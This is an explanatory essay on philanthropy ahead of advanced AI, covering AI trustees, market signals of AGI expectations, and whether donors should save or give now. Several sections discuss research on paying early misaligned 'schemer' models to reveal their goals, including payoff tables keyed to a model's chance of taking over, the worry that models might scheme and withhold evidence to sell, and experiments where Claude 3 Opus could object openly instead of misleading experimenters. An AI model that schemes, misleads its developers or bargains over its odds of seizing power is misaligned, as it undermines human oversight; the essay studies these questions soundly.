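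An AI trustee would have no authority of its own today, because AI systems are not legal persons. A deed could require human trustees to follow the advice of a stored AI system, but someone would still have to take them to court if they ignored it. A legislature could also dissolve the trust, as the English Parliament dissolved the chantries. AI would help most where trustees neglect the trust's purpose or gradually depart from it.

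The Institute for Law & AI's *Treaty-Following AI* applies the idea to governments. An AI agent would obey its government except where an order would breach a particular treaty. Before acting, it would find the relevant provisions, compare possible interpretations and estimate the risk of a breach. It would refuse if the risk was above a limit, which the treaty could set. This might let weaker countries trust a leading country's promise to share the wealth from AI, which they could not otherwise enforce once they had fallen far behind.

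AI systems are already quite good at legal argument. In 2025, researchers anonymously entered AI-written submissions in the Jessup competition, a mock trial in international law. The submissions received average to superior scores, some nearly perfect, although the judges found the legal analysis weaker than the organisation. *Treaty-Following AI* describes another experiment, in which the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis asked models to identify rules of customary international law, which come from what states do and what they believe the law requires. The models described the correct method but had instead relied on a general search that included reports by non-profits. Newer models may score higher, but that would not show that the reasons a model gives are the ones that produced its answer.

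An enforcer is hard to trust if nobody can inspect it. MacAskill says treaty enforcement would require people to understand clearly what an AGI's neural network is set up to do. Each country would also have to confirm that the other was running the agreed system. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of ways to verify AI agreements warns that current AI chips may not be secure against well-funded states, and that AI capabilities are growing faster than evaluators' ability to test them. The two sides could try to design a chip together, but *If you can't trust then verify* argues that this would probably fail, because each would fear that the other's spies had tampered with it. A donor who appoints an AI trustee has a similar problem, because the company that built the trustee might have a stake in the disputes that the fund was set up to influence.

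Even an honest AI enforcer would have to interpret its instructions in a changed world. If a deed protects "AI systems" and people later merge their minds with machines, the enforcer could reasonably include or exclude them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest giving several fresh copies of the original system the evidence in different orders and comparing their answers. If the answers differ, the deed was ambiguous and someone has to choose an interpretation. A donor could name that person in advance, but this would bring back some of the human discretion the AI was meant to remove.

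A pledge made today also has to survive until these tools exist. If they arrive in 15 years, a pledge with an 8% annual risk of failing, the rough figure for AI companies' promises so far, has a 29% chance of lasting that long. A legal fund with a 1% annual risk has an 86% chance. MacAskill's example of success is the American constitution. Its liberal values have lasted, in modified form, for more than two centuries and might one day pass into institutions that AI enforces. But many people chose to keep the constitution going, and most donors cannot count on that kind of support.

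### Promises that people make to AI systems

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes making promises to AI systems. Suppose a company has built a misaligned model, meaning one whose goals conflict with what its developers intended. The model is too weak to seize power and will soon be obsolete. The company could offer to pay it for help, such as revealing its real goals or working honestly on safety research. Most of the money would stay in escrow until after the transition, when better tools might show whether the model had kept its side of the deal.

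The model would then face much the same risks as the donor with a million-dollar fund, and it would have other reasons to doubt the offer. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, by Finnveden, points out that people control much of what AI systems see, so a model can't easily check what people tell it. Developers also routinely lie to models in experiments, and a promise of payment could be another experiment. Once the model had helped, the company would have what it wanted and could keep the money. The model could not sue, and developers might have replaced it by the time payment was due.

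People would also have trouble relying on the model's word. A deal made in one conversation may not bind the same model in other conversations, and by default it will not remember the negotiation. Redwood Research suggests training the model on documents about the deal so that it knows the terms in every conversation. A model might also accept a deal without having anything to offer, perhaps because agreeing seemed like the expected answer. Payment could depend on a later investigation, but this would be unattractive to a model that cared mostly about the near future.

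Doubt makes deals expensive. Suppose an AI system values resources in proportion to their amount, gets everything if it takes over and gets nothing if it tries and fails. If its chance of success is q and it thinks there is a chance c of being paid, it will prefer the deal only if the share of all resources on offer is greater than q/c:

| Chance of taking over | Promise is certain | 80% chance of payment | 20% chance of payment |
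|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 62.5% | No offer is enough |
| 1% | 1% | 1.25% | 5% |

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* shows that paying a powerful AI to cooperate could be astronomically expensive, using the example of an AI with a 50% chance of taking over and a promise that is certain to be kept. Redwood's proposal is for models with at most about a 1% chance, which would be much cheaper to pay. But even 1% of all resources is more than any foundation owns, so a company would have to promise wealth it did not yet have, as OpenAI did with its profit caps.

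How much an AI would have to be offered also depends on what it wants. If its satisfaction rose with the square root of its resources, a model with a 1% chance of taking over would accept just over 0.01% of the resources a takeover would bring, instead of 1%, provided it fully believed the promise. Some models might accept even less, such as a donation to a cause they favoured. Nobody knows how common such preferences will be.

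### Making the promises believable

A separate legal body could hold the money. Redwood Research suggests a foundation whose trustees would represent the interests of AI systems without breaking the law or endangering people. The model would then depend mainly on the trustees and less on the company that wanted its help. If payment is due in 15 years and the earlier estimates of risk are roughly right, a model with a 1% chance of taking over would want about 3.5% of all resources if it had only a company's pledge, but 1.2% if the money was already in a fund. A turbulent transition would make both promises less believable.

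The law is poorly suited to such a foundation, because the beneficiary is not a person who can complain. Redwood therefore recommends choosing trustees who care about the task. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (Nardo, 2025) relies even more on particular people keeping their word, and less on courts being willing to rule for an AI system. Giving AI systems the right to own property and sue would help, but Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* reports that some researchers consider these rights useful but not essential.

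Companies could also build a reputation for honesty. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* develops Finnveden's suggestion that companies state when they intend to tell AI systems the truth. According to Transformer, real offers would carry a special "honest" tag, and companies would compensate AI systems they had deceived in safety evaluations. Adopting the policy early would give companies time to build a record that later models could learn about in training, but those models would still have to believe that the company follows the policy. A company that stopped lying to its models altogether would also lose many of its current safety tests.

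*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends putting more effort into deals that both sides can complete and verify soon. A company that pays a model this month doesn't have to convince it that a fund will survive the transition to advanced AI. But immediate payment works only where people can quickly check what the model has done. Redwood wanted to delay payment because people often can't do that.

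According to Transformer, paying models for evidence of past scheming could also teach them to scheme and keep the evidence to sell. The law professor Peter Salib, who co-wrote the game-theory argument for AI rights, told Transformer that revealing bad intentions might leave a model worse off despite the payment, since its developers would probably modify it or withhold it from use. A believable offer would have to compensate the model for that loss.

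### Keeping retired models

A promise to pay a model decades later means little if nobody preserves the model. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights (the numbers that define a trained neural network) of every model it releases publicly or uses significantly inside the company. The promise lasts for at least as long as Anthropic exists. The company also said it would interview models before retiring them and record their preferences about future models, but it did not commit to acting on those preferences.

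Anthropic's promise to store its models' weights is one of the easier promises for an AI company to keep, since storing a model costs very little compared with running it for customers. Storage would also make it easier to pay a model later, because investigators could study the model and its trustees could ask what it wanted. But the promise gives a model no money and no right to run again. Anthropic could change the policy, which doesn't cover what would happen if the company failed or a government took it over. A foundation with its own copies would protect the weights better, if Anthropic were willing to hand over such valuable technology.

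### What models have done when offered payment

In early 2025 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic tested whether a deal would make a model more honest. They gave Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model released in 2024, tasks that went against its preferences. In some versions it could object openly instead of misleading the experimenters, and an objection could earn a donation of up to $4,000 to causes it chose. Transformer reports that Claude took the deal more than 75% of the time and that the researchers did donate $4,000.

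The money made no additional difference, however. Claude's behaviour changed just as much when the researchers offered only to pass its objection on to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. This suggests that a credible way to object affected this model's behaviour more than payment did. Money might still have an effect, since the offer without payment may already have changed the behaviour of every copy that an offer could influence.

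*Agent free beer* describes a simpler test in which researchers gave eleven AI agents a $5 payment card as a thank-you gift, to spend however they wished. Seven refused, and the three that spent the money all gave it to charity. Even if the agents chose independently, a sample of eleven is consistent with a true refusal rate anywhere from about 31% to 89% for agents like these. The charitable choices could reflect stable preferences or training that rewards models for sounding selfless.

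Researchers can learn from such experiments without settling whether a model has feelings. Alexa Pan, who studies deals at Redwood, told Transformer that AI systems only need to act as if they can make deals. Experiments on current models can therefore show which offers change behaviour, whether a model applies a deal consistently, and whether companies pay when they said they would. Every payment also adds to a record that later models may encounter in training.

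Predicting how those later models will behave is much harder. Claude 3 Opus could not expect to gain much by refusing a deal, whereas a model with a real chance of seizing power would give something up by accepting one. Developers may also train future models in ways that change their goals. Neither experiment tested a promise with a long delay. Researchers could offer similar models the same sum now, in a year or after the transition, and vary whether the company or an independent foundation holds it. If the models accepted the foundation's offers more often, that would be evidence that they distinguish secure promises from insecure ones, but it would not show that the money would be there when it was due.

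## What interest rates and share prices reveal about expectations

A government that sells a 30-year bond today must repay it in the 2050s. Investors who expect AI to transform the economy before then should value the bond differently from investors who don't, so economists have tried to infer those expectations from prices. A donor could use their results to judge how fast other people expect wealth to grow and whether the assets that would benefit from AI are still cheap.

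### Why people who expect change save less

Suppose a woman spends $50,000 this year and expects to spend $65,000 next year. For simplicity, suppose also that the value she gets from an extra dollar is inversely proportional to her spending (economists call this log utility). She will lend a dollar now only if she gets back at least $1.30 next year. If she also wants 1% for waiting, she needs about $1.31. If everyone is in her position, nobody will lend for less, so the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) has to rise to about 31% a year.

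Now suppose she expects to go on spending $50,000 but thinks there is a 23% chance that everyone will be dead within the year. She has only a 77% chance of being alive to spend the repayment, so she again asks for about $1.31. A very high interest rate would therefore be consistent with people either expecting to be much richer or fearing that everyone will die.

For small values, the general rule is:

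r = ρ + g/ε + m

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is impatience, g is the expected growth of spending per person and m is the annual risk of extinction. The number ε measures how willing people are to shift spending from one year to another, and is unrelated to the elasticity between capital and labour. It equals 1 in the example. Uncertainty about growth lowers r, because people save more when they might become poorer. If ε is 1 and annual growth has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the reduction is about 2 percentage points.

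*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) applies this rule to AI. With 1% impatience and ε equal to 1, growth of 1% a year implies a real interest rate of 2%, close to recent rates, while growth of 30% a year implies a rate of 31%.

Investors are not certain of 30% growth, however, and a chance of it raises interest rates much less than certainty would. Suppose people think there is a 50% chance that growth will jump from 1% to 30% after 15 years and stay there. The 30-year rate then rises from 2% to only 4.3%. A bond's payout is worth very little to people who have become enormously rich, so its price depends almost entirely on its value if growth never jumps. If people instead see a 50% chance of extinction, the rate is 4.4%.

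### Real rates since 2022

Chow and colleagues tested the link between growth and interest rates using inflation-linked bonds, whose yields measure real rates directly, and professional forecasts covering 89 countries. When forecasters raised their ten-year growth expectations by one percentage point, real rates rose by 0.2 to 1 point, with an average of 0.53. At that average, a jump in expected growth from 1% to 30% would raise real rates by about 15 points.

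Applying these findings to an intelligence explosion means extrapolating far beyond the data, because the researchers dropped cases in which growth forecasts moved by more than half a percentage point between surveys. Changes in expected growth also explained at most 10% of the variation in interest rates.

The evidence that fear of death reduces saving comes from studies of individuals. In Malawi, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy. Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Both groups had concrete medical information, and people may react less to an abstract warning about AI.

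Long-term real rates are still low. In late 2025, American inflation-linked government bonds yielded a little under 2% over ten years and about 2.5% over thirty. Klein, who writes the economics newsletter The Overshoot, noted in 2026 that real yields were meaningfully lower than at the start of the 1990s productivity boom. The Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (March 2026) discussed why Silicon Valley's growth expectations still had not shown up in interest rates.

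Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first argued in a forum post that interest rates were low either because transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or because markets were badly underestimating it.

A 30-year rate of 2.5% is compatible with a higher chance of short timelines than this choice implies. If the rate would be 2% without AI, the extra half point is consistent with roughly a 14% chance of extinction or explosive growth by the middle of the period. If ageing populations and other forces would otherwise have held the rate at 1%, the implied chance is about 36%. These figures are very rough because nobody knows what the rate would have been without AI. But they suggest that investors as a group are far from certain of a transformation, unless something else is holding rates down.

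New goods could weaken the link between expected growth and interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Someone who expects only more of today's food and furniture has little reason to save, but someone who expects doctors to be able to reverse ageing in 2040 has an excellent reason to. Chow and colleagues accept that if new goods kept an extra dollar as valuable as before, faster growth would not raise rates at all, though the fear of extinction still would.

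### What happened when labs released new models

Event studies measure how prices change around news, so they don't require a guess at the normal rate. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released major models. Long-term American bond yields fell around these releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. On the simple theory, exciting AI news should have raised yields.

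The falls were largest around the 17 releases after which users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected general AI sooner. There was no clear change around the 13 releases after which they expected it later. If release dates were random within each year, chance would produce a result this extreme about 4% of the time, using 15 trading days on each side of a release and correcting for the number of bonds tested. A test that doesn't make this assumption about dates gives 8%. The overall result is not statistically significant when using 30 days on each side.

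Under a standard model, the falls would mean that each release lowered expected annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or cut the annual chance of an extreme outcome (extinction, or such abundance that money is pointless) by about 0.1 percentage points. Over 30 releases, expected annual growth would have fallen by 1.5 percentage points, or the annual chance of an extreme outcome by 2.9. It is hard to believe that record AI progress made investors so much more pessimistic about growth, and Andrews and Farboodi consider several other explanations.

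Safe interest rates could fall even if AI speeds up growth, because the people who buy safe bonds may not be the people who gain from AI. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to almost zero. In the model, workers who expect to lose their wages and can't invest in risky assets put whatever they can into safe ones. The extra return on shares over safe assets grows from 6 percentage points to more than 20.

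Another explanation is that growth makes the government a safer borrower. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Lustig, Kung and Paron use official estimates that when growth slows, federal spending falls by only about eight cents for every dollar of lost tax revenue. Faster growth would therefore greatly improve the budget. They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual productivity growth would make the existing debt $1.3 trillion more valuable. If this explained the falls, insurance against an American default should have become cheaper around the releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in its price.

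Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that bond yields fell after releases of closed models but rose after releases of open ones, which anyone can download. This could be because investors expect open models to spread the gains from AI more widely, but bond prices alone can't establish that.

*Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) examines the long-run real rate implied by bond prices, which had risen by about one percentage point since 2020 or 2021. Over three-day windows around 26 AI releases, that rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points. AI releases therefore don't explain the rise, most of which happened between 2021 and 2023, though a slower change in beliefs might not show up on release dates. The two event studies use nearly the same list of dates, so their agreement is weaker support than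 agreement between independent studies would be.

AI investment can also push interest rates up even if nobody expects AGI. A Reuters column cites a Goldman Sachs estimate of $7.6 trillion in AI investment over five years. Companies that borrow heavily to fund it compete with other borrowers for savings, even if they are building data centres for ordinary software.

### A race to own capital

Maresca's earlier model reaches the opposite conclusion about interest rates. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, assumes that AI replaces all human workers on the day it arrives. The wages they earned then go to whoever controls the AI labour, and each household's share of that labour depends on how much capital it owns at that moment:

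household's share = (its capital)^λ ÷ (sum of every household's capital^λ)

The parameter λ (lambda) measures how much a household's wealth affects its share of AI labour. At 0, every household gets the same amount. At 1, a household with twice the capital gets twice as much, and at 2 it gets four times as much. The table shows how two households would divide AI labour if one were twice as rich as the other, followed by the interest rates in the model's first year. The ranges come from two sets of AI forecasts, one by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and one from Metaculus.

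| λ | Richer household's share | One-year rate | Thirty-year rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 3.1% | 5.7% to 7.2% |
| 1 | 67% | 9.9% to 16.3% | 12.2% to 12.5% |
| 2 | 80% | 10.5% to 17.7% | 12.9% to 14.1% |
| 4 | 94% | 10.9% to 18.5% | 13.3% to 15.4% |

Rates rise so much because capital, unlike bonds, gives its owner a claim on AI labour. Suppose $100 of capital earns $3 over the next year, with a 5% chance that AI arrives during the year and the capital also secures AI labour worth $140. That chance adds $7 to the expected return, so a lender will want about 10% interest to hold a bond instead.

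In Maresca's model, interest rates rise even though people save far more, at first about 80% of output, whereas in the simpler theory they rise because people save less. This saving makes ordinary capital less productive, so the return on machines falls while the interest rate stays high. Savers as a group gain nothing, because the households are identical and save equally, so each ends up with the same share of AI labour as if none had competed for more.

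Maresca admits that saving 80% is unrealistic. The model also fixes the total amount of AI labour, but a household that missed the first allocation could actually buy more chips later. Real rates have stayed far below 10%, which suggests that most people either don't expect AI soon or don't expect to lose their place if they are poor when it arrives. For a donor who does expect both, government bonds would be the wrong asset to own when AI arrives.

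Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher* quotes Maresca saying that the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities". Forecasts range from almost zero to 16%, so a donor can learn little about AI timelines from the safe interest rate until economists know which mechanism dominates.

### Higher dividends, lower share prices

Trammell and Patel expect automation to raise the dividends of an index fund but warn that share prices may fall. That could happen because buyers discount future dividends at the interest rate, which might rise by more than dividend growth does.

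Suppose a share pays $1 a year and both dividends and the economy grow at 1%. If ε is 0.5 and impatience is 1%, the interest rate is 3%. The share is worth $1 divided by the gap between the interest rate and the growth rate, or $50. If expected growth rises to 10%, the interest rate rises to 21% and the price drops to about $9. Dividends then double about every seven years, but the price takes about 18 years to return to $50. Trustees who spend only the dividends would be better off, but any who had to sell in the first year would lose about four-fifths of their money.

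Faster growth raises share prices if ε is above 1, lowers them if it is below 1, and leaves them unchanged at exactly 1, where the two effects cancel. Chow and colleagues cite a mortgage study that puts ε at 0.1, which would mean a severe fall in prices, but their own bond estimates imply a figure of nearly 2. Economists therefore can't say with confidence whether good news about AI should raise or lower the market as a whole.

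The share prices of single companies are no easier to interpret. A low price for an AI company could mean that investors expect extinction, nationalisation, strong competition or a breakthrough at an unlisted rival. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in either the S&P 500 or the shares of the chipmaker Nvidia around AI model releases.

### Whether markets underprice AI

On the Forethought podcast, MacAskill and Davidson argue that markets don't seem to have priced in the returns the two expect from AI investments. Believers in efficient markets reply that such a gap should not last. If a share will be worth $1,000 in ten years and investors require a return of 10% a year, they should pay up to $386 for it today. If it sold for $100, anyone who knew its future value could profit greatly by buying it, and their buying would push the price up.

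Investors could also profit before AGI arrived. Someone who bet against 30-year bonds yielding 2.5% would gain about 41% of the amount staked if other investors changed their minds and the yield rose to 4.3%. So even people who expect extinction have a reason to trade on their beliefs now, provided other investors come to agree with them while there is still time to spend the profits.

The reply is strong against the idea that nobody has noticed AI, but weaker against the idea that most investors have noticed it and underestimate it. The people most confident that advanced AI will arrive soon own little compared with the government bond market, and a bet that is eventually right can still bankrupt them if prices move against them for several years first.

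High returns would not prove that markets had made a mistake, because even a safe investment would grow tenfold in under nine years if it earned 31% a year.

A donor might still find bargains in an efficient market. In the earlier example, people are about 44 times richer after 30 years if growth jumps than if it doesn't. If ε is 0.5, an ordinary consumer values an extra dollar about 1,900 times less in the boom than without it, and so will sell a claim that pays only in the boom very cheaply. If a donor's influence depends on their share of wealth, their influence per dollar falls only 44-fold, so they should buy such claims. If ε is 1, the value of a dollar to the consumer also falls 44-fold and the bargain disappears.

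### The missing price of unpaid claims

Some of investors' fears don't show up in the relative prices of assets. Suppose one bond promises $100 in ten years, another promises $50 on the same date, and without AI they would sell for those amounts. If investors come to believe there is a 20% chance that nobody will honour any financial claim by then, the prices fall to $80 and $40, but the first bond still costs twice as much as the second. Andrews and Farboodi prove more generally that the ratio between the prices of two assets that pay on the same date depends only on the futures in which money is still worth something.

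The fear lowers both prices, which adds about 2.3 points a year to the interest rate. But impatience, fear of extinction or hope of great wealth could do the same. Investors also can't insure against the event, because nobody would honour the insurer's promise either. They can profit only by selling to someone else before it happens or by spending the money early.

Relative share prices can carry some information about the political risks to particular holdings. If investors thought the American government would take half of every AI company and leave other firms alone, AI shares would fall relative to the rest. If they feared a coup in one country, that country's shares would fall relative to foreign ones. But a high price for an AI company relative to other shares is equally consistent with a 1% or a 40% chance that all property claims will fail.

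## Decision analysis: should donors save to act later?

Asset prices don't show whether anyone will honour a claim after the transition, so a donor has to rely on rough guesses when choosing between giving now and saving. A formula can at least show which guesses matter. It is based on Frank Ramsey's 1928 theory of saving, which Philip Trammell restated for philanthropists.

### Trammell's spending rule

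Suppose a foundation is the only funder of its cause. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* (2020), an essay that credits Trammell for this version of the rule, gives the share of its money that the foundation should spend each year:

s = (δ + r(η − 1)) / η

Here s is the share spent and r is the fund's annual return after inflation. The discount rate, δ (delta), is the sum of the annual risks that money becomes useless, that someone takes the fund, and that its trustees abandon its purpose, plus any decline in the opportunities to do good. η (eta) measures how quickly extra spending loses its value, and is the inverse of the ε in the interest-rate formula. Doubling the foundation's yearly spending halves the good that the last dollar does if η is 1, and cuts it to a third if η is 1.59.

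The rule comes from comparing a dollar spent now with a dollar kept for a year. The kept dollar earns r but faces the risk δ, so the foundation gains by waiting until its future spending is high enough that the drop in what an extra dollar achieves offsets the gain from waiting. This happens when spending grows at (r − δ)/η a year. The fund grows at r − s, and it can keep paying for this plan only if the two rates are equal. Solving for s gives the rule.

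When η is 1, s equals δ, whatever the return. Trammell tentatively estimates that institutions designed to last face a 0.5% annual risk of losing either their money or their purpose. At that rate, a foundation with $100 million would spend $500,000 in the first year. At the 10% rate suggested earlier for a turbulent transition, it would spend $10 million.

| η | Return | Share to spend each year if δ is 0.5% | If δ is 10% |
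|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5% | Nothing yet | 11.3% |
| 0.8 | 30% | Nothing yet | 5% |
| 1 | Any | 0.5% | 10% |
| 1.59 | 5% | 2.2% | 8.1% |
| 1.59 | 30% | 11.4% | 17.4% |

High returns are therefore a reason to save only if η is below 1. If η is above 1, a foundation that expects to be much richer should spend more today, because it will soon have more money than good uses for it. Satchell and Thorp (2008) similarly concluded that what matters for charitable endowments is whether this elasticity is above or below 1, rather than how much the trustees dislike investment risk.

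Nobody has measured η for the kind of influence the donor wants. According to a comment on *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy*, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, used a value of 1, and the charity evaluator GiveWell sometimes uses 1.59. Those figures describe how much less an extra dollar is worth to a richer person, which is only a rough guide to how fast a funder runs out of good projects.

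The rule also treats the risk as constant. Suppose it is 10% a year for ten years and then 0.5% forever. If η is 1, the foundation should spend about 1.25% in the first year, far less than 10%. It will probably fail before the ten years are up, but the long safe period afterwards is valuable enough to justify saving for it. A donor who was sure that money would stop mattering in five years should instead spend about a fifth of the original fund every year. A dangerous transition is a fairly weak reason to spend quickly unless the donor also doubts that money will be useful afterwards.

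### What other donors do

Most causes have several funders, some more impatient than others. Trammell (2021) models this situation in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*. In the simplest cases, impatient donors do all the early spending and patient donors do all the later spending. The gain from acting patiently, compared with spending on an impatient donor's schedule, typically grows without limit as the patient donor's share of the money shrinks. In an earlier report, Trammell (2020) found that a patient donor often does best to invest everything until they are rich enough to subsidise others' later spending.

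This advice assumes that the other donors spend too early. If most of their money won't be available for several years, as may be the case in AI philanthropy, the same reasoning favours giving now, because the cause is short of money today and will have plenty later.

Concern for the distant future doesn't settle whether a donor should save, either. *Patient vs urgent longtermism* tentatively recommends that people who give great moral weight to future generations spend rather than save, whether they expect the crucial decisions soon or much later. It is slightly more favourable to saving for those who expect them soon, as the donor here does.

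### The case for waiting

In an episode that Forethought released on 30 July 2026, MacAskill and Davidson argue that donors should spend most philanthropic money during the intelligence explosion rather than before it. Their case rests partly on returns of 10 to 100 times, but also on their view that the most useful period for spending begins with AGI.

AI labour would remove the hiring bottleneck. Today, a research institute with ten times its present budget would not produce ten times as much research, but MacAskill and Davidson think a donor could later expand it by renting more computing power. L Rudolf L made a similar argument about talent in general.

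Mental work would also become cheap compared with other things. MacAskill and Davidson expect a period of "crazy philanthropic bargains" for donors who adapt faster than large institutions. If a study that costs $1 million today cost $10,000 by then, a fund that had grown tenfold could pay for 1,000 times as many studies. That would be a huge gain in biodefence or moral philosophy, but not in a lawsuit against equally well-equipped opponents.

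One proposed way to prevent value drift is to give the money irrevocably to an independent foundation. The 2020 essay on discount rates shows why this could make a large difference. Surveys of people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and work to where they do the most good, suggest that about 10% a year drop out or stop giving. At that rate, a donor has a 59% chance of keeping the same purpose for five years. If a new foundation could match Trammell's estimate of 0.5% a year for institutions, its chance would be about 98%. But his estimate came from a cursory look at old foundations, and an ordinary foundation set up in 2026 might do worse.

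MacAskill and Davidson themselves raise several doubts about saving. Other people's new money might crowd out the donor's, too much spending could attract grifters and distort a field, and a richer world might offer fewer good opportunities. MacAskill worries most that donors who wait will have less chance to learn from their grants. If each round of making a grant and learning from the result takes six months, a donor who starts three years before the intelligence explosion gets six rounds of practice, while one who starts when it begins may get only two before the main decisions are made. More AI labour might not shorten those rounds.

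They consider the case for waiting much weaker for small donors. A likely reason is that a donor with $50,000 can give all of it to the best project available today, while one with $5 billion would soon fully fund the best projects and have to give the rest to worse ones.

Forethought describes the conversation as early-stage research. MacAskill also showed a written draft to a few people, including staff at Manifund, an online platform for charitable grants. The draft had apparently not been published by the end of November 2026, when Forethought's *William MacAskill* page listed no article on the subject and his latest piece there was from June. The draft's numbers may change.

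### Manifund's reply

According to Manifund, the draft estimated that a large donor might want to give away 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund, which replied in August 2026, recommends 30% to 50%. Ignoring investment growth, a donor who gave away the same share of their remaining budget each year from then would need to give about 1.5% a year to meet the draft's figure and 10% to 18% a year to meet Manifund's. If η is 1, Trammell's rule would give each of these rates for a foundation facing an annual risk of the same size.

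Manifund's main argument against waiting is that other donors own the same assets. In its example, a donor could provide half of all funding by giving $1 billion this year. If the donor waits, the money grows tenfold to $10 billion. But AI company employees and other future donors also hold AI shares. At today's share prices they would give $100 billion a year, and after the same tenfold growth they give $1 trillion a year. The donor's $10 billion is then only 1% of the total.

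This fall from a half to 1% comes entirely from money that exists today but that its owners can't yet give away. Investment returns don't contribute to it. If AI stocks rose a hundredfold, the donor would have $100 billion and the others would give $10 trillion a year, so the donor's share would still be 1%. MacAskill and Davidson's claim about returns and Manifund's claim about influence could therefore both be right.

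The value of the donor's money does not necessarily fall in proportion to their share. If η is 1 and the same opportunities are available at both dates, giving $1 billion now does about 70 times as much good as giving $10 billion later. If η is 0.5, so that good projects run out more slowly, giving now does about 2.6 times as much good. Waiting does more good only if η is below about 0.35.

A reader objected that nobody can count on the high returns, because if the profits were certain, many more people would buy the obvious AI shares. Manifund replied that total giving would grow faster than those investments in any case. The previous section's doubts about whether markets underprice AI therefore matter less to Manifund's argument than to MacAskill's.

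### How much money is coming

The example depends heavily on the figure of $100 billion a year. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) cites Ransohoff's estimate that leading American AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. In the Asterisk discussion, Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, put the philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic donors at perhaps $400 billion and thought it reasonable to assume that 10% of that would be spent each year. The political theorist Rob Reich replied that rich people have usually given away only 1% to 1.5% a year, even after well-publicised campaigns to make them give more.

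| Giving by AI donors at today's prices | After tenfold growth | The donor's share, with $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $4 billion a year (1% of $400 billion) | $40 billion | 20% |
| $40 billion a year (10% of $400 billion) | $400 billion | 2.4% |
| $100 billion a year (Manifund's example) | $1 trillion | 1% |

Even in the top row, the donor's share drops from 50% to 20%. But these totals cover all charitable causes. If only 1% of the $400 billion in the middle row went to the donor's cause, the donor would provide 71% of its funding and would have gained by waiting. A donor who wants to influence how people treat AI systems should ask how many of the new donors care about that issue. Many might, since they work on AI.

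Anthropic's stock market listing has made some of these sums easier to estimate. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, reports an estimate of $156 billion, at roughly $95 a share, for the company's Public Benefit Fund, the shares that employees have pledged and the company's matching gifts. The estimate excludes the founders' pledge. Four days later, the share price was $87.64 and the total had fallen to about $144 billion.

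The total could also rise quickly. Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company to the fund each time the company's value rises 50%. TechCrunch reported that these increases are measured from the $83 offer price, so the first would come at $124.50 a share. At that price the existing commitments would be worth about $204 billion.

None of this money will arrive immediately. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait up to a year from the listing. The Public Benefit Fund has no timetable for paying out. Employees can put shares into a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity that gives the donor a tax deduction straight away and lets them recommend grants later. The law sets no minimum payout for these accounts. Industry figures suggest that they pay out 15% to 20% a year on average, but many accounts may pay out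 nothing.

Berger concludes that donors who have cash today should try to spend faster, to cover the period before the new money arrives. This argument is stronger for giving in 2027 than in 2030. Once the new money arrives, crowding will depend on how quickly the new donors spend. If they give away 10% a year while their shares earn 30%, their wealth will keep growing and a patient donor can't expect to outlast them.

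The new money will not reach every kind of work, either. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that Anthropic will not use the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. *We need unhobbled donors*, a May 2026 post, adds that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, can't take money from the OpenAI Foundation because an evaluator must be independent of the companies it examines. The law also limits direct gifts to a political campaign to $7,000 per donor, so a very large fund can't replace many small donors. Advocacy and independent oversight could therefore stay short of money during a philanthropic boom, and a donor who saved for them would face less competition.

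### Early grants and lost influence

Manifund also argues that grants made now create later funding opportunities. A new organisation needs time to work out what to do and earn outsiders' trust, and a grant made in 2029 can't give it a track record going back to 2027. *We need unhobbled donors* applies this argument to the large new funders, which will probably begin by choosing among existing organisations. An early gift of $200,000 might therefore determine which organisation later receives $20 million.

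MacAskill partly agrees. In a passage that Manifund quotes, he distinguishes between ordinary donations, investing to give more later, and spending now so that a donor can give more effectively at the crucial time. He thinks the third will often look best. Manifund replies that most ordinary donations already help donors give more effectively later. That is true of a grant to a new research institute but much less true of a grant that buys malaria nets.

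Donors who wait can permanently lose political opportunities. Manifund expected people to spend $20 billion on the 2026 American elections, and it argues that having wise leaders during the intelligence explosion would be extremely valuable. Those elections are now over, so donors who saved their money can't use the returns to influence them. Donors would also have faced a lot of competition, since $100 million would have been 0.5% of the expected spending.

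MacAskill suggests that donors could later let a trustworthy AI run a foundation. Manifund thinks a donor who waits for that and then gives the AI hundreds of billions of dollars to make AI safe has more or less let AI take over. It would rather spend the money while people still have power, using existing AI.
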